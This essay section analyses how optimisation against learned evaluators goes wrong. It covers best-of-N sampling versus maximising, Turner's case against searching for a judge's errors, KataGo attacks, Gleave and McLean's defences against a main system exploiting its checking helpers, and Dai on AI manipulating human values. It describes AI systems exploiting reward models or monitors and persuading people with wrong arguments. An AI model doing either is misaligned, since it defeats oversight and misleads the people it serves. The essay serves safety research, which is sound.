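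The critics' better argument is that people use a generator to produce typical examples, but use a value to rank options and pick one that is better than typical. A generator's single most probable text would be a poor choice of essay, because it is something like one word, or the same word repeated if we correct for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a judge who is still accurate about essays much better than the usual ones.

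Salvatore and colleagues' results support the critics on the narrow point that a classifier can give very high scores to pictures that show nothing, even when the search stops well short of the true maximum. They don't address Grace's claim that networks learn ordinary examples without leaving out important parts.

 

People make hardly any mistakes when they label photographs of faces, but they are much worse at recognising good plans, so a network that learned their ratings of plans perfectly would learn their mistakes too. A capable system will probably learn human values as facts about people, much as it learns chemistry, but knowing what people value is different from being guided by it. Language models represent a good deal about harm before safety training begins, and the face analogy doesn't show whether such knowledge will govern what an agent does.

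### Sampling, picking the best of a few, and maximising

The way a system uses its scores matters a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose a generator draws an ordinary face 999,999 times in a million and green goo the other time. A judge gives ordinary faces scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, but mistakenly gives goo 50.

| How the system picks a picture | Average score if it is a face | Chance that it is goo |
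|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 5.0 | 0.0001% |
| Best of 16 samples | 9.4 | 0.0016% |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 9.99 | 0.1% |
| Best of 1 million samples | almost 10 | 63% |
| Highest score the generator can produce | – | 100% |

Picking the best of 16 pictures gives most of the possible improvement at almost no risk. Searching further barely improves the faces, and eventually the result is likely to be goo. A search over all possible pictures could do even worse, because it would include pictures that this generator never draws, and the judge might score some of those at 500.

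The system could also sample at random from the pictures that score above some threshold. With a threshold of 8, about five pictures in a million would be goo, but with a threshold of 10, all of them would be. Sampling is therefore safe only when the request is for something the generator produces fairly often. For extremely rare things, sampling amounts to maximising.

Defenders think an agent could plan more safely by combining a model that generates realistic plans with a judge that favours good ones. Critics doubt that the most useful plans would be realistic by the standards of past data, since a much better future would probably look strange today. They predict that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a face classifier steered it. Defenders answer that a planner can learn from its own results and so widen its range of realistic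 plans. The evidence on adversarial examples supports the assumption that the judge makes rare, large errors, but it doesn't show how far beyond ordinary plans an agent would need to go.

### Turner's case against self-deception

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that learned evaluations will contain errors that a search could exploit, but denies that an agent has to look for them. Turner illustrates this with two versions of a child, one who wants to work hard and behave well, and one who wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

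At first the two children act alike. As the second child becomes cleverer, he notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and overrates plans that involve spending time near the gym. Eventually he finds a meaningless pattern of scribbles that would get an absurdly high rating. The first child has no reason to look for such a pattern, because drawing it isn't hard work.

By the same reasoning, somebody who picks the most enjoyable of five plans for a day out is using an evaluation to choose, not searching for whatever would get the highest possible evaluation. An agent that knows its judgement can be fooled has a reason to avoid some searches, just as a sensible person wouldn't pay a consultant to write the most convincing plan possible. Turner also points out that an agent maximising a score over all possible plans would go wrong even with a goal as simple as petting dogs, which suggests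 that the fault lies in the design and not in the difficulty of learning human values.

The most serious reply is that an agent can exploit an error without meaning to fool itself. Suppose an agent values diamonds, and its concept of a diamond also covers a cheap imitation that never came up in training. When the agent thinks about how to get more diamonds, making the imitation will look like a clever new method. Turner's defenders answer that the agent's habits of thought come from what produced diamonds in training, such as studying geology, so the agent won't necessarily pursue an overrated option just because one exists. That seems right for familiar tasks, but it is less reassuring if developers want the agent to find methods that nobody has thought of, because the agent may be unable to tell a brilliant solution from an exploited error.

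The optimiser's curse can also affect an agent that has no intention to cheat. Turner accepts this but expects the errors to stay small when an agent compares a few sensible plans. Another objection is that agents that search harder might outcompete those that hold back. Turner replies that maximising over everything is wasteful, because the agent has to defend its evaluation against inputs that its own search keeps finding.

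The results on reward models mostly don't affect Turner's argument, because they concern training and Turner's claim is about how a finished agent makes decisions. But they do raise the question of how developers would train an agent like the first child rather than the second, since training rewards high ratings in both cases.

KataGo is a closer test, because it plans with a learned evaluation. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one simple attack won 99% of games when KataGo did not search, but lost once KataGo used 32 search steps per move. The ring attack still won 76% of games when KataGo used 10 million steps. Planning can therefore correct some errors in an evaluation and leave others in place. In both cases an opponent steered the game towards the error, so neither result shows a planner steering towards errors in its own evaluation.

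### Living with vulnerable components

Gleave and McLean assume that components will be exploitable and ask how to limit the damage. Most plans for alignment use a helper, such as a reward model or a tool for inspecting networks, to train or check a main system. A main system that exploits its helper may end up with bad values. In 2023 Gleave and McLean gave a 45% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness only after AI had transformed society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They hoped for a late solution partly because of the history of cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another until some modern ciphers resisted attack.

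They suggest keeping the main system away from any helper it doesn't need for training, so that it can't learn to exploit a helper meant only for checking. Developers could also use several different kinds of helper, in the hope that at least one would detect a problem. Where a helper has to provide the training signal, they could start from a system that imitates people and apply only a little optimisation, such as picking the best of a few samples.

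Another proposal is to periodically reset the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled by the same trick twice. If the retrained system behaves differently from the old one, the old one may have been exploiting the helper.

These proposals accept that learned standards are wrong on some inputs and try to weaken the search for those inputs. The evidence on adversarial examples supports the assumption that helpers are vulnerable. It also shows a weakness in the proposals. Helpers of the same kind may all fail together, because attacks often transfer between models and reward models share many errors. Gleave and McLean acknowledge that most adversarial examples look like incompetence, and that an incompetent system is unlikely to be a grave danger. They worry that a capable main system will exploit an incompetent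 helper.

### Human values on unusual inputs

Human judgement is the standard of correctness in all of these arguments. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argues that human values may also work only within a small range of familiar situations. A well-meaning AI system could take people outside that range by giving them great power very quickly, by inventing far more addictive entertainment, or by producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that tries to find out what people want most may in effect be searching for adversarial examples against them.

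A person's values seem to define the right answer for that person, so it isn't obvious what would count as a mistake. Dai has no formal definition of a mistake, but suggests that people apply their values to mental models of a situation, and that these models can break down when the situation is too strange. Unlike an image classifier, people can check their intuitions by reasoning, but Dai replies that reasoning and intuition can fail in the same direction, and gives cults and conspiracy theories as examples.

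Gaziv and colleagues' attacks on human vision make Dai's suggestion more plausible, but they don't test moral judgement, where people can usually take their time and talk to others.

If Dai is right, an agent that matched human judgement exactly would still misjudge some unusual plans. Turner's argument would also offer people less protection than it offers the agent. Few people go looking for arguments that would corrupt their values, but an AI system might do the searching, either to please them or on behalf of somebody else. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a person has changed their mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from a good argument.
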